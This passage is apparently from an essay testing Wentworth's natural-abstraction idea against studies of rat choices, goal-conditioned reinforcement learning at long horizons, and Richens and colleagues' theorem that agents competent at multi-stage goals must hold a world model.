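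This definition works the same way however distant the goal is. Someone who wants to pass a café and someone who wants to pass a bakery will divide up the routes differently, whether the shops are around the corner or in another country. But agents with opposite goals have the same telic states, because reversing a ranking preserves its ties. For example, the two agents who disagree about the gas tank's valve are both indifferent between two futures whenever the valve is equally likely to hold in each.

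The theory is also compatible with Wentworth's reply. Under the theory, two ways of behaving are equivalent if they lead to equivalent experiences, and the 2025 paper accepts that the world's causal structure limits which states an agent can construct. So two actions are equivalent if noise removes the difference between them before that difference affects anything the agent cares about, as in Wentworth's 2020 argument. The theory doesn't predict how often this happens.

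To apply the theory to animals, Amir, Niv and Langdon analysed rats' choices in a well-known experiment. A smell told each rat whether sugar water was available on the left, on the right or on both sides. For a block of trials, one side gave either a larger drink or a quicker one, and the rats had to discover which. The researchers assumed that each rat was trying to increase a weighted sum of three quantities:

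- large drinks minus small ones;
- short delays minus long ones;
- choices of the right side minus choices of the left.

They then looked for the weights that gave the rat's actual history the highest score, requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats had significantly larger weights for large drinks and short delays, but not for the right side.

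This method of inferring goals scores behavior with a weighted sum, so the best weights are always proportional to the rat's average differences. If a rat averaged 0.3 more large drinks than small ones per trial, 0.4 more short delays than long ones, and equal numbers of left and right choices, its weights would be 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The weights therefore summarize what the rats obtained. They confirm that the rats like to drink more and sooner, but don't show how the rats divided up their experiences.

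*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024), an expanded version, gets slightly closer to the animals' own representations. One rat's reaction times were correlated with its telic state, but not consistently with how many trials it had done. The telic state here is a running score of how well things have gone, so the rat may simply have been more eager after doing well. Each reward also came in the same trial as the rat's choice, so this is another study of near goals.

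### Programs with distant goals

Machine learning researchers vary how far away goals are because programs often fail to reach distant ones. In a typical experiment, a program learns from recordings of a simulated robot and then has to reach a state the experimenter chooses.

One approach is to have the program estimate how many steps remain from each state, with later steps counting less. Far from the goal, neighbouring states then have almost the same value, and small errors can put them in the wrong order. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study a remedy in which the program treats k steps as one. Suppose the goal is d steps away and another state is Δ steps closer to it. The difference in value between the two states is

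γ^((d−Δ)/k) · (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The table gives the difference for γ = 0.99 and a state ten steps closer.

| Distance to the goal | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 steps | 0.07 | 0.74 |

If the program's estimates are typically wrong by 0.3, it needs the coarser scale to recognise progress towards the distant goal. When Δ is small compared with d, the best coarseness k is about −d ln γ, so for γ = 0.99 it rises by about one for every hundred steps of distance. In simulated mazes, the researchers also found that the best k increased with distance in every environment. In one of them, the values for k = 1 stopped tracking real progress at a distance where those for k = 8 still tracked it well.

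These results support the idea that distant goals call for coarser summaries, and show that no single level of coarseness suits every distance. But the reason differs from Wentworth's, because the details get lost in the program's errors and discounting, while the maze preserves them perfectly. Dutenhefner and colleagues didn't test whether programs with different distant goals group the states in the same way.

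*Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) gives some reason to expect that far-reaching goals would depend only on redundantly transmitted information. It studies a table of which states an agent is likely to visit later in a small maze of rooms and corridors. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.999 extends the effective horizon from about 20 steps to about 1,000. At the longer horizon, states that lead to the same places have similar entries, so the table roughly groups them by room. An agent heading for any distant room could use this grouping, but one looking for a coin on the floor of its own room would need more detail.

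*Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) tested whether a representation learned for one goal helps with another. A neural network learned to find a hidden reward on an 8 × 8 grid. The researchers then froze the part that represented locations, moved the reward, and retrained the rest. Networks that had also learned to predict further ahead adapted faster. In networks trained only on rewards, the area around the reward tended to take up extra space in the representation. A goal can therefore distort a representation, and training on long-range prediction can make it more widely useful. Fang and Stachenfeld varied how far ahead the network predicted, but the reward was always on the same small grid.

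The nearest thing to a direct test is *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026), which varies how far away a program's goals are during training. For each moment in a recording, the researchers pick a state that the robot reached later and treat it as the goal. They prove that a later goal never reveals more about the robot's present action than an earlier one does. If S is the state now, A the action and S₊ₖ the state k steps later, then

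I(A; S₊ₖ | S) ≥ I(A; S₊ₘ | S) whenever m > k.

The reason is the same as in the first step of the Telephone Theorem's proof. For example, a robot arm can move three cubes to their places in six different orders. If all six are equally common, seeing which cube reaches its place first provides log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information about where the arm started, while the finished arrangement provides none.

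When the information falls to zero, the robot's present action is equally likely whichever distant state it will reach. This is roughly what Wentworth would predict, although it concerns actions rather than summaries. The experiments with trained programs seem consistent with this. When the goals in training were more distant, small changes to the goal had less effect on what the program did, and small changes to its surroundings had more.

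But much of this convergence was a fault, because the programs became less sensitive to nearby goals as well as distant ones. Those that learned purely by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby goals, even when a perfect planner broke the task into short stages. Adding unrelated goals to the training data also made programs less sensitive to goals, so distance isn't the only possible cause.

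Zhou and colleagues partly corrected the fault by training each program to respond to its surroundings as a program with only nearby goals would. On tasks with three cubes, the success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent. The original program's actions depended on all the cubes, while the improved one's depended mainly on the cube it had to move next. To reach a distant goal, the program had to represent the details that mattered for the current stage. Those details may be the same for many distant goals, but the researchers didn't compare them across goals.

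### A shared model, or a more detailed one?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough multi-stage goals must have a model of its environment, which seems to support both sides. Two such agents in the same environment must both have this model, even if they are currently pursuing different goals. This fits Wentworth's expectation that general intelligences can pick up almost any natural abstraction.

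But the theorem also requires more detail as goals gain stages. For a perfect agent, it guarantees an estimate that is off by at most half of the true probability once the goals have enough stages. An outcome that happens half the time requires nine stages, and one that happens once in a thousand times requires about 8,000. In the gas, by contrast, fewer facts are worth knowing as the goal gets further away.

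The two results differ because the stages are subgoals and don't measure distance. When a goal is about the total from a hundred attempts, the first attempt counts as much as the last. The goal therefore concerns near events as well as distant ones, and no information about the early attempts is lost, unlike in the gas. So the theorem doesn't show that more distant goals require more detail, or that distance makes agents agree. Agents must share a model because of the wide range of things they can do. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so it can't explain why an agent would think in terms of pressure instead of molecules.

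Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of stages the agent could handle well. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, the researchers made agents more capable by giving them more data, which could have improved both the model and the performance, so the experiment doesn't show that giving an agent longer goals makes it learn more about its world.

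Cifuentes identifies two further limits. The agents in the proof can take as long as they like, and the result might fail if they had limited time. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could do as well as possible without knowing anything about the states.
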